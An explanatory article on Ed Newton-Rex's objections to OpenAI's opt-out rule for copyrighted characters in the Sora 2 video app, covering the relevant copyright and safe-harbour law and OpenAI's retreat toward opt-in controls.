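# Ed Newton-Rex's criticism of OpenAI's opt-out rule for copyrighted characters in Sora 2

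## What OpenAI's opt-out rule said, and who Newton-Rex is

Sora 2 was a video generator that OpenAI released on 30 September 2025 together with a social app called Sora. Users typed a description and got back a clip of up to ten seconds, with dialogue and sound effects, which they could post to a feed where others could watch and remix it. In the first days after the release, OpenAI applied an opt-out rule to copyrighted characters. Anyone could put SpongeBob SquarePants or Pikachu in a video unless the copyright owner told OpenAI to keep the character out. Under an opt-in rule, OpenAI would have needed the owner's agreement first. Ed Newton-Rex, a composer and former AI executive who campaigns against training AI on creative work without permission, criticised the rule on the day it became public, and within a week OpenAI said it would move towards asking owners first. OpenAI closed the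 app on 26 April 2026 and set 24 September 2026 as the date for shutting down the API, the interface through which other companies' software could use the model, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

### The terms of the rule

The Wall Street Journal reported the rule on Monday 29 September 2025, the day before the launch, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. According to Babu's summary of the report for the news agency Reuters, *OpenAI's new Sora video generator to require copyright holders to opt out*, OpenAI had begun notifying talent agencies and studios during the previous week, and owners who did not want their material in Sora's videos would have to say so explicitly. Even the companies OpenAI contacted first therefore had only about a week before the app opened. Cartoon Brew, an animation news site, expected that independent artists would have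 to find out for themselves.

OpenAI officials confirmed the core of this to Reuters at launch. In *OpenAI launches new AI video app spun from copyrighted content*, they said that television and film studios and other copyright owners had to opt out, and described the rule as a continuation of OpenAI's policy on generated images. ChatGPT's image generator could already recreate the worlds of Star Wars and The Simpsons, as Axios noted in *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025). Reuters also reported, citing only unnamed people, that Disney had opted out before the launch. That fits users' reports, relayed in Gizmodo's *The First 24 Hours of Sora 2* (2025), that the app rejected requests for Darth Vader and Mickey Mouse, both Disney characters.

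Jackson (2025) reported in *OpenAI's Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character* that, according to the Journal's sources, OpenAI would not accept a blanket opt-out covering everything an artist or studio owns, and rights holders would need to report the specific violations they found. OpenAI later confirmed the refusal on the record, telling The Guardian in *OpenAI Promises More 'Granular Control' to Copyright Owners* that owners could flag infringements through a "copyright disputes form" but that no artist or studio could have a blanket opt-out. Varun Shetty, OpenAI's head of media partnerships, said the company would "block characters from Sora at their request and respond to takedown requests".

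An owner could therefore ask OpenAI either to block a particular character or to remove a particular video after someone had made it. A studio with a long catalogue had to list its characters one by one, and any it forgot stayed available.

*How Sam Altman Played Hollywood* (Cho, 2025) quotes an agency executive who compared notes with people in similar talks and found that "we're all hearing different things": OpenAI had told some executives that it would need permission for both likenesses and intellectual property, and had told others the opposite. The A.V. Club's *Hollywood agents say Sam Altman double-crossed them* reports that several of Cho's sources also said OpenAI had no formal opt-out mechanism, only a link that worked more like a way of reporting infractions. The sources were anonymous and in a dispute with OpenAI, so their charge that the company deliberately misled them should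 be treated with some caution. Their description of the link is easier to accept because it is close to what OpenAI itself calls a disputes form.

### Living people got the opposite default

OpenAI required consent from the start for the use of a person's likeness, meaning their recognisable face or voice. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told the Journal that "our general approach has been to treat likeness and copyright distinctly", as quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *OpenAI's Sora promises 'unprecedented realism' in AI-generated videos*. In the *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the safety document that accompanied the release, the company committed to blocking videos of real people, except users who had agreed to appear. To agree, users recorded a short video of themselves and completed what Reuters calls a "liveness check", in which the app asked them to turn their head in different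 directions and recite a random string of numbers. They could then choose who could put them in a video, see every clip they appeared in, including other people's unpublished drafts, and withdraw permission at any time.

OpenAI launched Sora 2's feature for users' own likenesses as "cameos" and later renamed it "characters", which invites confusion with copyrighted characters. The passage on "consent-based likeness using characters" in the current text of OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) concerns users' own faces and voices, not cartoon characters such as SpongeBob. Under the same document, copyright owners can request takedowns. OpenAI also blocked attempts to generate music that imitated living artists or existing works, without anyone having to ask. The company was therefore willing to protect some creative work by default, but it did so for music and not for cartoon characters.

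Despite the consent rule, the actor Bryan Cranston had appeared in videos without his permission within three weeks of the launch, and OpenAI strengthened its guardrails, the filters that make a model refuse certain requests or block certain outputs. The rule also did not cover the dead. MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025) reports that, after complaints from Martin Luther King Jr.'s family, OpenAI cited "strong free speech interests" in depicting deceased public figures but let their estates opt out. The clear contrast is therefore between OpenAI's rules for fictional characters and for living people, though the app did not always enforce the latter as intended.

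### What people made in the first days

Sora 2's feed filled with copyrighted characters immediately. 404 Media's *OpenAI's Sora 2 Copyright Infringement Machine Features Nazi SpongeBobs and Criminal Pikachus* describes videos on the app of Pikachu stealing Poké Balls from a CVS pharmacy and SpongeBob, dressed as Hitler, giving a speech about the "scourge of fish ruining Bikini Bottom". Other clips put Rick and Morty, the leads of an adult cartoon series, inside video games. Gizmodo found their voices and drawing style fairly accurate.

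Sora 2 sometimes generated copyrighted characters that users had not asked for. One user asked for a young woman riding a dragon through a flower world in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio, and got what Gizmodo recognised as an anime version of the film *The NeverEnding Story*. Another asked for a "photorealistic raccoon" and, as Jackson (2025) reported in *Sora 2 Can Generate Pikachu and Other Copyrighted Characters*, got a convincing imitation of Rocket Raccoon. Rocket belongs to Marvel, which is owned by Disney, the only studio that had reportedly opted out already.

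### What an owner of a character owns

Copyright in a character lets its owner decide who may copy it, use it in new stories or pictures, and distribute the results or show them in public. US courts protect a character separately from any one film or episode if it is distinctive enough to be recognisable wherever it appears. Anyone may use the idea of a cheerful talking sponge, but SpongeBob, with his particular face, clothes and manner, is protected. A new story about him is a derivative work, meaning a work based on an existing one. The right to make or license derivative works also belongs to the owner, so inventing the plot of a clip is no defence.

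Under OpenAI's default, "characters or visual styles from popular franchises" could appear in Sora 2 clips unless blocked, according to CNBC's *OpenAI's latest Sora video generator needs approval before creating individuals* (2025). Copyright does not generally protect a style itself, so an owner has a weaker claim against a clip that merely looks like Studio Ghibli's work than against one that contains a Ghibli character.

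Copyright owners sell permission to use their characters, but they also withhold it. According to 404 Media, Nintendo and the Pokémon Company once sued a fan over an unofficial Pokémon party with free entry at a Seattle bar, and demanded $5,400 for the poster. Such companies are partly protecting their characters' reputations. Jackson quotes Alina Trapova, a copyright scholar at University College London, as saying that "Nickelodeon would certainly not want a racist SpongeBob". Mark Lemley of Stanford Law School told CNBC, in *AI Sam Altman and the Sora copyright gamble* (2025), that he expected many of the cartoon videos to infringe copyright and thought OpenAI was exposing itself to "quite a lot" of lawsuits.

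OpenAI's best answer in an American court would be fair use, the doctrine that permits some uses of copyrighted work without permission. Barkin, in *OpenAI's "Sora" Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate*, goes through the four factors that judges weigh together:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it adds something new or has a different purpose from the original;
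- the nature of the original, with creative work getting more protection than factual work;
- how much of the original the new work takes, and whether it takes the "heart" of it;
- the effect on the market for the original.

Barkin thinks OpenAI would have trouble with all four fair use factors when a clip stays close to its source. The first factor became harder to satisfy in 2023, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* that a commercial use with the same purpose as the original will probably count against fair use unless the copier has another justification. An entertaining clip made from an entertaining cartoon looks a lot like such a use. Parody is a better argument for OpenAI, but OpenAI would have to apply it to particular videos and couldn't use it to justify a rule that allowed every character by default.

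### Training and output

All of this concerns output, which is what a model produces for a user, in this case a video. Training is the earlier stage, when a developer builds the model by having it process large numbers of existing works. A developer can train a model on every episode of a series and then add a filter that keeps the characters from reaching users. A model can also produce a character even if its developer never got a file from the studio, because trailers, clips and fan art are widely available online.

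The Sora 2 opt-out almost certainly applied only to the model's output. Shetty spoke of blocking characters and taking down videos, not of removing works from the training data. Jackson adds that OpenAI began contacting studios about a week before the launch and is unlikely to have retrained the whole model in that time. Gizmodo likewise points out that OpenAI may have trained the model on Star Wars even though users could not generate Disney's Darth Vader.

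OpenAI has described its training data only in general terms. The system card lists publicly available information from the internet, material from partners, and material from users and OpenAI's own trainers and researchers, but it names no film or series. The Washington Post had tested the previous version of Sora earlier in September 2025 and, according to Gizmodo, got a clip that closely resembled the Netflix series *Wednesday*, down to the lettering of the title. Netflix said it had not given OpenAI any content for training. Such a close match is good evidence that the model had processed images from the series, but it doesn't show where OpenAI found them.

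In the system card, OpenAI describes one filter that checks the user's prompt before the model generates anything and another that checks the finished video's frames and audio. It presents both as defences against content such as sexual material and violence, without mentioning copyrighted characters. A prompt check alone would have done little to stop the raccoon clip, since the user had not mentioned Rocket. OpenAI would have had to recognise the character in the finished video. So long as the model has learned what Rocket looks like, this kind of opt-out can block him only as reliably as the filter recognises him.

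The law also separates the stages. Barkin treats whether training on a work without permission infringes copyright as a separate question from whether the generated video does, and OpenAI could win on the first and lose on the second. In the months before the launch, American judges in cases against Meta and Anthropic had found training to be fair use, provided, in Jackson's summary, that the model cannot recreate the original. Sora 2's users, however, were showing that it could recreate originals.

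### Ed Newton-Rex

Newton-Rex came to the dispute with experience of training AI in the industry. He began building software that composes music in 2010 and founded a company around it, Jukedeck, in London in 2012. From 2015, anyone could use its website to choose a genre, a length and the moment for a climax, and get an original piece in about twenty seconds. The pieces were free for personal projects, or up to $199 with the copyright included, and people made more than a million of them. Newton-Rex wrote the probabilities of notes and chords into the first version by hand, so it did not learn from recordings or scores. By 2017 Jukedeck had replaced those rules with neural networks, which learn patterns from examples, so developers who use them need a source of music for training. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, bought the company in 2019.

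Newton-Rex later ran the audio team at Stability AI, best known for the image generator Stable Diffusion. He resigned over the training of AI models on copyrighted work without its creators' consent and began campaigning for them, and *Time* magazine named him one of the most influential people in AI, as Hachette Book Group's *Ed Newton-Rex* notes. He also founded Fairly Trained, an organisation that certifies AI models whose developers trained them on licensed data. OpenAI's offer to block characters that studios named applied only to the model's output, not to the training data that Fairly Trained's certificate covers.

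## Newton-Rex's objections to the rule

Newton-Rex had objected to Sora since OpenAI first presented it, with one-minute clips, on 15 February 2024. That day he wrote on X that nobody could deny such models would compete with the work used to train them and with the people who made that work. He asked what OpenAI had trained the model on and whether the owners had consented, and he called for regulators to step in. He did not mention characters then, but he did in posts between 29 September and 3 October 2025. LunarCrush, a social media tracker, has copied these later posts with some punctuation missing and the longest ones cut short.

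### What copyright is for

On 29 September, the day the Wall Street Journal reported the rule, Newton-Rex asked "what is the point of copyright law" if OpenAI got away with it. He wrote that the law would then have been "utterly broken by AI lobbying" and that creative people had to unite against the rule.

Copyright law normally requires the owner's permission before a work is used, but OpenAI's rule allowed use unless the owner objected. Jason Bloom, who chairs the intellectual property litigation group at the law firm Haynes Boone, made the same objection to CNBC. He said a company can't announce that it will use everybody's work unless they tell it not to. "That's not how copyright works," he said, in remarks excerpted in Haynes Boone's *Bloom in CNBC on OpenAI’s Copyright Gamble* (2025).

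Disney made this objection directly to OpenAI in a letter quoted in TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Stresses Hollywood’s Uneasy Alliance With AI*. It told the company to exclude all Disney material from Sora, called the unauthorised copying and display of its characters infringement, and said it was "not required to 'opt out'" to preserve or pursue its rights. Disney had reportedly opted out before the launch anyway. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big studios, likewise said of OpenAI that preventing infringement "remains their responsibility", not the rights holders', according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Legal Chief Moves Nimbly When Copyright Backlash Hits* (2025).

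If Disney is right, OpenAI's rule didn't change the law, and an illustrator who had never heard of the disputes form could still sue over a clip. But Newton-Rex was warning about what would happen if OpenAI got away with the rule, and copyright does little for an owner who can't afford to enforce it.

Mark Lemley of Stanford was more measured than either of them. Stanford Law School's *OpenAI launches Sora 2, an AI video app* (2025) quotes him as saying on launch day that OpenAI was opening itself up to lawsuits "in particular cases". The qualification matters because a court would compare a given video with a given character rather than simply strike down the opt-out policy. In Stanford Law School's *Sam Altman and the Sora copyright gamble* (2025), he also compares the owners to Taylor Swift, who would not want videos of herself saying things she never said.

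Newton-Rex's charge about lobbying has the least support. OpenAI introduced the rule without any change in the law. He had spent much of 2025 fighting a British government plan to loosen copyright for AI companies, partly with a nearly silent album by more than 1,000 musicians, which probably explains why lobbying was on his mind. A month after the launch, he pointed to an American tech lobby group that had asked President Trump to have the Justice Department intervene in copyright lawsuits on the AI companies' side. He took the request as a sign that the companies expected to lose in court. But if the industry still had to ask for such help, its lobbying had not yet broken copyright law.

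### The notice-and-removal defence

Besides fair use, OpenAI has another possible defence that comes closer to justifying an opt-out. Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 shields online services from damages when their users post infringing material. The copyright owner has to find and report the material, and the service then has to remove it. YouTube relies on this "safe harbour". Andres Guadamuz, a copyright scholar, suggested on his blog TechnoLlama that OpenAI might be counting on it too, which would explain the talk of opt-outs. He called the strategy risky because nobody had tested it in this setting.

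A service has to meet several conditions, among them these four from Morgan Lewis' *The Limits of Safe Harbor* (2026):

- it does not know of the infringement, or of facts that would make it obvious to a reasonable person;
- it removes infringing material quickly once it has notice;
- the infringement happened at the direction of a user;
- it does not profit from infringement that it has the right and ability to control.

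OpenAI could argue that it lacked the required knowledge of infringement. In *Viacom v. YouTube*, a federal appeals court held that a service loses its protection only if it knows of specific infringing items and leaves them up, as law student Mackenzie Shane explains in Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman*. OpenAI clearly expected studios' characters to appear, since it warned the studios before the launch, but that general awareness isn't enough. It could also point out that the app was free at launch and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, was still saying the company would "have to somehow make money for video generation". Denying that it had control would be harder, because it already filtered both the prompts and the finished videos.

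The third condition is the most serious obstacle. Congress was thinking of storage, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's examples, quoted by Digital Law Online, were server space for a user's website, a chatroom or another forum where users post material. Hosting a clip on Sora's feed after a user has posted it looks much like that. But before the user could post it, OpenAI's model had to draw SpongeBob, animate him and give him a voice, based on the user's description. Bloomberg's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* includes the remark "YouTube didn't create the work. Midjourney created the work", which applies equally well to OpenAI.

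A ruling on the stock-image company Shutterstock gives OpenAI more reason to worry. When a photographer sued Shutterstock, the Second Circuit, which had decided the YouTube case, agreed that the company met most of the safe harbour's conditions but left open whether the infringement came from storage at a user's direction. According to Morgan Lewis, a platform may lose the safe harbour if it carries out "manual, substantive, and discretionary review" of what users submit. If a company can lose its protection by reviewing uploads by hand, it ought to lose it more easily by generating the work. OpenAI could answer that its model does not exercise the kind of discretion the judges had in mind.

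Midjourney, which sells an AI image generator, has already raised section 512 as a defence. Disney and Universal sued it in June 2025 over images of their characters, and Warner Bros. did the same in September. In its answer to Warner, Midjourney invoked the section's safe harbour and said the studios could have sent it takedown notices. The lawyers Bloomberg consulted disagreed on whether the safe harbour should apply.

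In June 2025, after reading Disney and Universal's complaint against Midjourney, Newton-Rex wrote that "this is the end of Midjourney". That was at least premature, because the case has moved slowly. MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026) reports that Midjourney asked in July 2026 for judgment against the studios' claims, arguing that a service isn't liable for contributing to infringement merely because some users use it to infringe. The studios replied that Midjourney was misreading a Supreme Court decision from March, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. That decision limited internet providers' liability for what their customers do, but the studios argued that it still allowed claims over intentionally promoting infringement. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) notes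 that on 29 September 2026, a year to the day after Newton-Rex's first post about the opt-out, a magistrate judge was approving the terms on which Midjourney would hand over its training data.

The studios have done better so far against MiniMax, the Chinese developer of the Hailuo AI video generator. According to Bloomberg's *Disney’s Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026), a federal judge in California refused to dismiss their case in May 2026, finding it plausible that Hailuo's near-perfect likenesses of their characters were both direct and secondary infringement. Direct infringement means that the company itself did the copying, so a defence designed for users' uploads is a poor fit. The judge decided only that the claims could go forward, but the safe harbour still looks much more likely to cover OpenAI's hosting of the feed than its generation of the clips.

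### The complaint about training

On 30 September, after the app's release, Newton-Rex called it "the worst of social media and AI". He said OpenAI had designed it to be addictive, filled it with slop (a common insult for careless AI-made material), and trained the model "on other people's videos without permission".

He is probably right about permission for at least some of the data, since a video can be publicly available online without its owner having agreed to its use.

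Training without permission may still be lawful, though Newton-Rex's February 2024 argument about competition has some support. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a case about training on books, but stressed that the authors who sued had failed to assemble the right evidence. As Brooklyn Law School quotes him, he found it hard to imagine that fair use could cover a hugely profitable tool enabling "a potentially endless stream of competing works" that could significantly harm the market for the originals. A studio with enough evidence of lost sales or licences might therefore succeed.

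Blocking characters could not have answered this complaint, because it did not take anyone's films out of the training data.

### A bargain with the big studios

On 1 October Newton-Rex said he thought OpenAI was "gambling that they can deflect the big lawsuits" with an offer to the studios most able to bring it down. The studios could use OpenAI's API to make their own productions more cheaply, and if they opted out, OpenAI would stop people generating their characters. He wondered whether any big studio would "stand up for the rest of the industry and sue anyway".

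The rest of the industry would need such a lawsuit because a court's ruling can help copyright owners who were not part of the case. If a judge held that OpenAI infringed copyright by generating SpongeBob, an independent animator could cite the decision, whereas a private agreement between OpenAI and a studio would give the animator no ruling to cite.

In the first week, the studios complained but did not commit to suing. Warner Bros. Discovery told OpenAI that its guardrails were failing to block Rick and Morty, and declined to comment to TheWrap on legal action. The Motion Picture Association demanded "immediate and decisive action". Steven Stein, an entertainment lawyer, said the Sora 2 videos were doing what the studios had sued Midjourney for, but it was unclear whether they would sue OpenAI. On 11 December 2025, Disney announced it would invest $1 billion in OpenAI and license its characters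 for use in Sora.

Newton-Rex had therefore correctly predicted that OpenAI would try to reach agreements with the owners it had most reason to fear. He was less accurate about the terms, because he had expected studios to settle for keeping their characters out, and Disney agreed to let its characters in. The evidence on cheaper production is also mixed. Guadamuz thought studios would want the tools to cut costs and would have been surprised if they weren't already negotiating for access. Bryn Mooser, co-founder of the AI studio Asteria, thought OpenAI had lost interest in helping people make films and wanted the studios' characters only "to sell TikTok-like viral memes".

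Creative Bloq's *Studio Ghibli politely declares war on Sora's AI slop* reports that Studio Ghibli and other Japanese companies, less accommodating than Hollywood, objected to Sora 2 that autumn. Their trade body, CODA, asked OpenAI not to train on its members' work without permission, so an option to block characters would not have satisfied them.

Small owners were in the weakest position. Shane notes that Disney's agreement reduces only Disney's risk, and only on OpenAI's services, while owners without its bargaining power stay exposed. Two days after Newton-Rex's post, OpenAI announced a switch to opt-in, which would in principle protect an unknown illustrator as well as Disney if the filters could recognise the illustrator's characters. Small owners may also gain from the big studios' lawsuits against Midjourney and MiniMax, because a ruling on generated characters could be used against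 OpenAI too.

### Making infringement normal

Newton-Rex made his most serious accusation on 3 October, the day Altman announced the change of policy. He wrote that he increasingly thought OpenAI was "trying to destroy the concept of copyright through desensitization". In his account, copyright threatened OpenAI's profits, so the company released Sora knowing that people would use it to generate protected characters. The clips would flood the internet, other companies would copy OpenAI, and the practice would become "the new norm used by millions". He believed the same thing had happened after ChatGPT, when other developers saw OpenAI training on copyrighted work and decided that perhaps they could too.

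Newton-Rex added that "Ghibli was a trial run". In March 2025 users of ChatGPT's new image generator had turned family photographs, pets and famous memes into pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, and OpenAI "largely encouraged" them, according to Fortune (2025). Newton-Rex had called the trend awful at the time, but he was most disgusted that people were celebrating how much it would upset Hayao Miyazaki, the studio's co-founder. He did not yet describe it as part of a plan. The comparison also has a legal weakness, because copyright protects characters but not animation styles. Someone who shares his suspicion could reply that a company trying to weaken the public's respect for copyright would have reason to start with something legal.

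Some evidence suggests that users quickly got used to having the characters. When OpenAI began blocking them, within a week of the launch, people filled the app with complaints. One clip showed Martin Luther King Jr. calling for an end to the blocks. Gizmodo's *You Can't Use Copyrighted Characters in OpenAI's Sora Anymore* describes "Sora obsessives" taking the news badly. But these were enthusiasts for an app that was still invitation-only, and they were annoyed at losing a source of entertainment. Their complaints are little evidence that the wider public had come to think less of copyright.

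Other companies also probably didn't need OpenAI's example, since Disney and Universal had sued Midjourney over generated characters more than three months before Sora 2 came out. The launch provoked resistance as well as imitation. On 2 November, Newton-Rex listed the criticism of Sora, especially from Japanese rights holders, among the signs that the creators' fightback was gaining momentum.

His claim about OpenAI's intentions is harder to support. The company almost certainly knew what users would make, because it had told studios in advance how to keep their characters out. The Decoder's *OpenAI suddenly remembers that copyright law exists* argues that OpenAI is unlikely to have been caught off guard after the Ghibli episode and years of lawsuits. But OpenAI could have expected users to infringe copyright without wanting to destroy it, and other explanations fit the same facts. Stein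 thought companies racing for market share skip the legal checks they would normally make. Ed Lee, a law professor at Santa Clara University, accused OpenAI of "highly orchestrated gaslighting" to get media coverage. Creative Bloq's *Did OpenAI really not see the Sora 2 copyright controversy coming* saw "a staggering lack of thought". None of them cites an internal document or an employee describing a plan like the one Newton-Rex suspected.

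Che Chang, OpenAI's general counsel, told Bloomberg Law that the launch was "absolutely not a press stunt" and that using the opt-out for publicity was "not intentional in the slightest". He has an obvious interest in saying so, and he was answering Lee's accusation rather than Newton-Rex's. In the same interview he described a "thoughtful, deliberative process" that included consulting rights holders before the release. That makes carelessness less likely, but it doesn't show what OpenAI hoped to achieve. OpenAI has also bought licences from companies including The Washington Post and Shutterstock. That would be odd if it hoped to abolish copyright, though a company facing several copyright lawsuits might buy licences to reduce its legal risk.

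OpenAI's marketing is more awkward for the company. *AI video models could be next big copyright battle* (Robertson, 2025) reports that the launch materials encouraged users to "take someone else's creation and put your spin on it". The line may have referred to remixing other users' clips, which was one of the app's main features. A studio's lawyer would read it as encouraging infringement, and could cite the Supreme Court's 2005 decision holding the file-sharing company Grokster liable for promoting its service as a way to copy films. But even that reading would show only that OpenAI encouraged infringement to attract users, which is a much more ordinary motive than the one Newton-Rex proposed.

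## OpenAI's reasons and the move to opt-in

OpenAI began to retreat from the opt-out rule three days after the launch. In *Sora update #1*, a post on his personal blog, Altman announced that owners would get more control over their characters and that OpenAI would try to share revenue with those who allowed their use. The post is undated, but Free Malaysia Today's *OpenAI to boost content owners' control for Sora AI video app* (2025) reported the next day that he had published it on Friday, and Futurism's *Opting In to Opt Out* also dates it to 3 October.

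### Altman's case for letting the characters in

Altman wrote that many owners of characters were "very excited for this new kind of 'interactive fan fiction'" and expected to gain from it, but wanted to decide how people could use their characters, "including not at all". Fan fiction usually refers to stories that fans write about existing characters, often without asking permission, whereas Sora made a finished video for the fan.

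Altman also argued that OpenAI could only learn what people would object to by releasing the app. At the company's developer day on 6 October, a reporter asked why the policy had changed. He answered that people had reacted differently to "actually seeing the thing" than to the theory of it, and that video "felt more different to images than people expected" (Field, 2025, *OpenAI wasn't expecting Sora's copyright drama*). OpenAI already allowed characters in ChatGPT's images. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, he said a video feels more lifelike than a picture and has "a stronger emotional resonance", so the characters' owners wanted stricter limits on it.

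Altman wrote that users were making far more videos than OpenAI had expected, often for very small audiences. He told Stratechery that no advertising model could pay for people sending memes to three friends, so users would have to pay for some videos. OpenAI made a vague offer to share this revenue with owners who allowed the use of their characters. It would work out the terms by trial and error, starting "very soon". Altman hoped the attention from fans would be worth even more to the owners than the payments.

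The best version of this case is that owners can't easily judge a use nobody has seen yet. A studio's lawyers would probably have refused if OpenAI had asked them before there were any examples. After a few days of real use, owners could see how much people wanted their characters and which videos they found unacceptable. That is a decent argument for a trial, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI had to include everyone's characters. If as many owners were excited as Altman said, OpenAI should have been able to find a few willing to go first. It had also already built a consent system for users' faces.

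Altman told Stratechery that far more owners had contacted him to get their characters into Sora than to keep them out, though he admitted that he had "a biased sample". Owners who objected were perhaps more likely to call their lawyers than to contact him. Two weeks after his post, Glenn Pudelka, a copyright lawyer, said early signs suggested that rights holders were not opting in, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Sora 2 Copyright Calculations Highlight New Role for Agencies as Risk Whisperers* (2025). Altman predicted that within about a year owners would be complaining that OpenAI put their characters in too few videos, but OpenAI closed the app before the prediction could be tested.

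Varun Shetty, the head of media partnerships, had given blunter reasons just before the change. In *OpenAI's Sora 2 Heralds the AI Era for Social Media* (Renbarger, Dotan and Weber, 2025), he said that too many guardrails would have held back users' creativity, that other companies allowed the same sorts of videos, and that OpenAI didn't want to be "at a competitive disadvantage". Bryn Mooser of the AI studio Asteria called this "a take you don't say out loud" in Newcomer's *Hollywood Sees OpenAI Turning its Back on the Movies*. Competition explains why OpenAI wanted the characters, but it gives their owners no reason to agree. Newton-Rex feared that other companies would copy OpenAI until infringement became normal, but by Shetty's account OpenAI was copying what other companies already allowed.

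### What changed and what did not

Altman described the new controls as "similar to the opt-in model for likeness but with additional controls". An owner might, for example, allow a character in comic videos but forbid offensive dialogue. He did not say whether a character could be used if its owner said nothing, which is what distinguishes opt-out from opt-in.

News outlets disagreed about whether the new policy was opt-in or opt-out. Gamereactor's *Sam Altman reveals "more granular control" for IP owners* reported that the policy was changing to opt-in, and Bloomberg Law later wrote that Altman had said Sora 2 would switch to an "opt-in" framework. Both were firmer than Altman had been. *Sam Altman says Sora will add 'granular,' opt-in copyright controls* was more careful, describing his use of the term "opt-in" as "suggesting" that OpenAI would block characters unless their owners had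 agreed. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI announces sweeping new copyright rule for Sora 2* told readers that they could now opt out, and eWeek's *OpenAI Is Going To Let Copyright Holders Opt Out of Sora 2* also described the policy as opt-out.

OpenAI's conduct is a better guide than the wording to whether the rule became opt-in. The company told Lee and Masunaga, for *Hollywood-AI battle heats up*, that it used guardrails to block well-known characters and had reviewers remove videos that broke the updated policy. Blocking famous characters before their owners ask is opt-in in practice. But an illustrator whose characters the filter couldn't recognise would still have had to find the videos herself and request their removal.

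Altman also warned that there might be "some edge cases of generations that get through that shouldn't". He promised that OpenAI would apply its approach consistently across its products after working on it in Sora, but he told Stratechery that the company still did "a lot of things" with images that it wouldn't do with video. On developer day, OpenAI released a preview of Sora 2 through its API. When reporters asked about safeguards there, Altman gave no specific answer.

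His post did not mention training. OpenAI did not offer to remove anything from Sora 2's training data or to ask permission before training its next model, and in late October it still insisted, according to Bloomberg Law, that training on protected material is fair use. The new policy therefore partly met Newton-Rex's objection about the characters but did not address his complaint about training.

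### Why OpenAI changed course

The order of events rules out some explanations:

- **Late September:** OpenAI told studios and agencies about the opt-out. One big talent agency heard of it through the grapevine and contacted OpenAI itself, and Cho describes their first talks as contentious.
- **30 September:** OpenAI released the app.
- **3 October:** Newcomer published Shetty's defence of the rule. Altman's post appeared a few hours later.
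- **6 October:** The Motion Picture Association issued its statement, and Altman answered questions at developer day.
- **The rest of that week:** Creative Artists Agency (CAA) and United Talent Agency (UTA), two of Hollywood's largest agencies, publicly attacked Sora 2.

The Motion Picture Association's public statement can't have caused the change, because it came three days after OpenAI promised that it would "soon" offer owners more control. In *MPA Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recent Release of Sora 2* (2025), the association's chairman, Charles Rivkin, responds to that promise. The association's members may have complained privately before then.

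The agencies have a better claim. CAA and UTA spoke publicly only after Altman's post, but IQ Magazine's *Talent agencies hit out at OpenAI's Sora 2* notes that their rival WME had opted out all its clients before they spoke. Lee and Masunaga call WME's response immediate, so it probably came before the post too. But WME's memo, as quoted by Music Business Worldwide, was about how artists' likenesses were used, as was much of the agencies' anger. Two of Lee and Masunaga's sources said OpenAI had planned to include actors unless they opted out, which OpenAI denies. Complaints about actors would explain better protection for actors more easily than a new rule for copyrighted characters such as SpongeBob.

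Legal risk applies directly to the characters. The studios were already suing Midjourney and MiniMax, and on launch day Lemley had warned of lawsuits. OpenAI knew about that risk when it chose the opt-out, so something must have made it look worse within three days, most likely the videos themselves. Studios could now show a court actual clips, such as those of SpongeBob as Hitler, instead of arguing about hypothetical ones. Lee and Masunaga report that some lawyers thought Hollywood's pushback might be a way of forcing OpenAI to buy licences. Fortune (2025) had found no lawsuit over Sora by 14 November, so if OpenAI changed the rule to avoid one, the change seems to have worked, at least for a while.

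Ed Lee, the law professor who accused OpenAI of gaslighting, suspected that the company had planned the whole sequence. After the Sora announcement, he wrote in ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025) that the media "get played like a fiddle". In ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Furor over Sora "opt out" for copyright owners* (2025), he pointed to two earlier launches that had caused an uproar. In May 2024, OpenAI released a ChatGPT voice that sounded like Scarlett Johansson, who had played an AI in the film *Her*, and Altman posted the single word "her". When ChatGPT's image generator came out the next year, Altman changed his profile picture to a Ghibli-style portrait of himself.

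The order of events gives some support to Lee's theory that OpenAI planned the retreat, and OpenAI did benefit from that order. Futurism argues that the promise of unlimited access to famous characters helped Sora reach the top of the App Store, and OpenAI kept those users when it changed the rule. But Shetty's interview weakens the theory. He defended the opt-out on the record only a day or so before Altman began to drop it, and his remarks annoyed the people OpenAI would soon be trying to win over. OpenAI would hardly have wanted that if it had planned the retreat, unless it had kept the plan from Shetty, its head of media partnerships. Private objections and growing legal risk are a simpler explanation, and they fit reasonably well with Altman's claim that OpenAI changed its mind after seeing how people reacted.

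Newton-Rex criticized the rule before OpenAI changed it, so he could have influenced the change, but there is no evidence that he caused it. Altman credited users, rights holders and "other interested groups" without naming him. Newton-Rex was one of many critics that week, and most of the others had clients or characters they could withhold from Sora. He does not appear to have commented directly on the new policy.

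### Complaints after the change

Altman said at OpenAI's developer day that users mostly criticized Sora as "way too restrictive" and were calling it "censorship". He told reporters that the company would "find ways to allow more over time".

Copyright owners and performers thought the change had not gone far enough. Warner Bros. Discovery told Lee and Masunaga that owners "do not need to 'opt out'" to prevent infringement. The leaders of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA said that honouring copyright "only through an 'opt-out' model" threatened the industry's economic foundation. They seem to have said this several days after Altman's post, which suggests they either didn't believe the rule had changed or hadn't understood the post as announcing a change. The blocks also failed to catch everything. Fortune still described Sora in mid-November as "rife with depictions no studio or agency would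 ever sign off on", though it acknowledged that OpenAI had clamped down on some of them.

OpenAI resolved the dispute over likenesses more quickly. By 20 October it had joined SAG-AFTRA and the talent agencies in supporting the NO FAKES Act, according to MPR News (2025). The federal bill was similar to a California law that requires performers' consent for digital replicas of them, but it did not cover cartoon characters.

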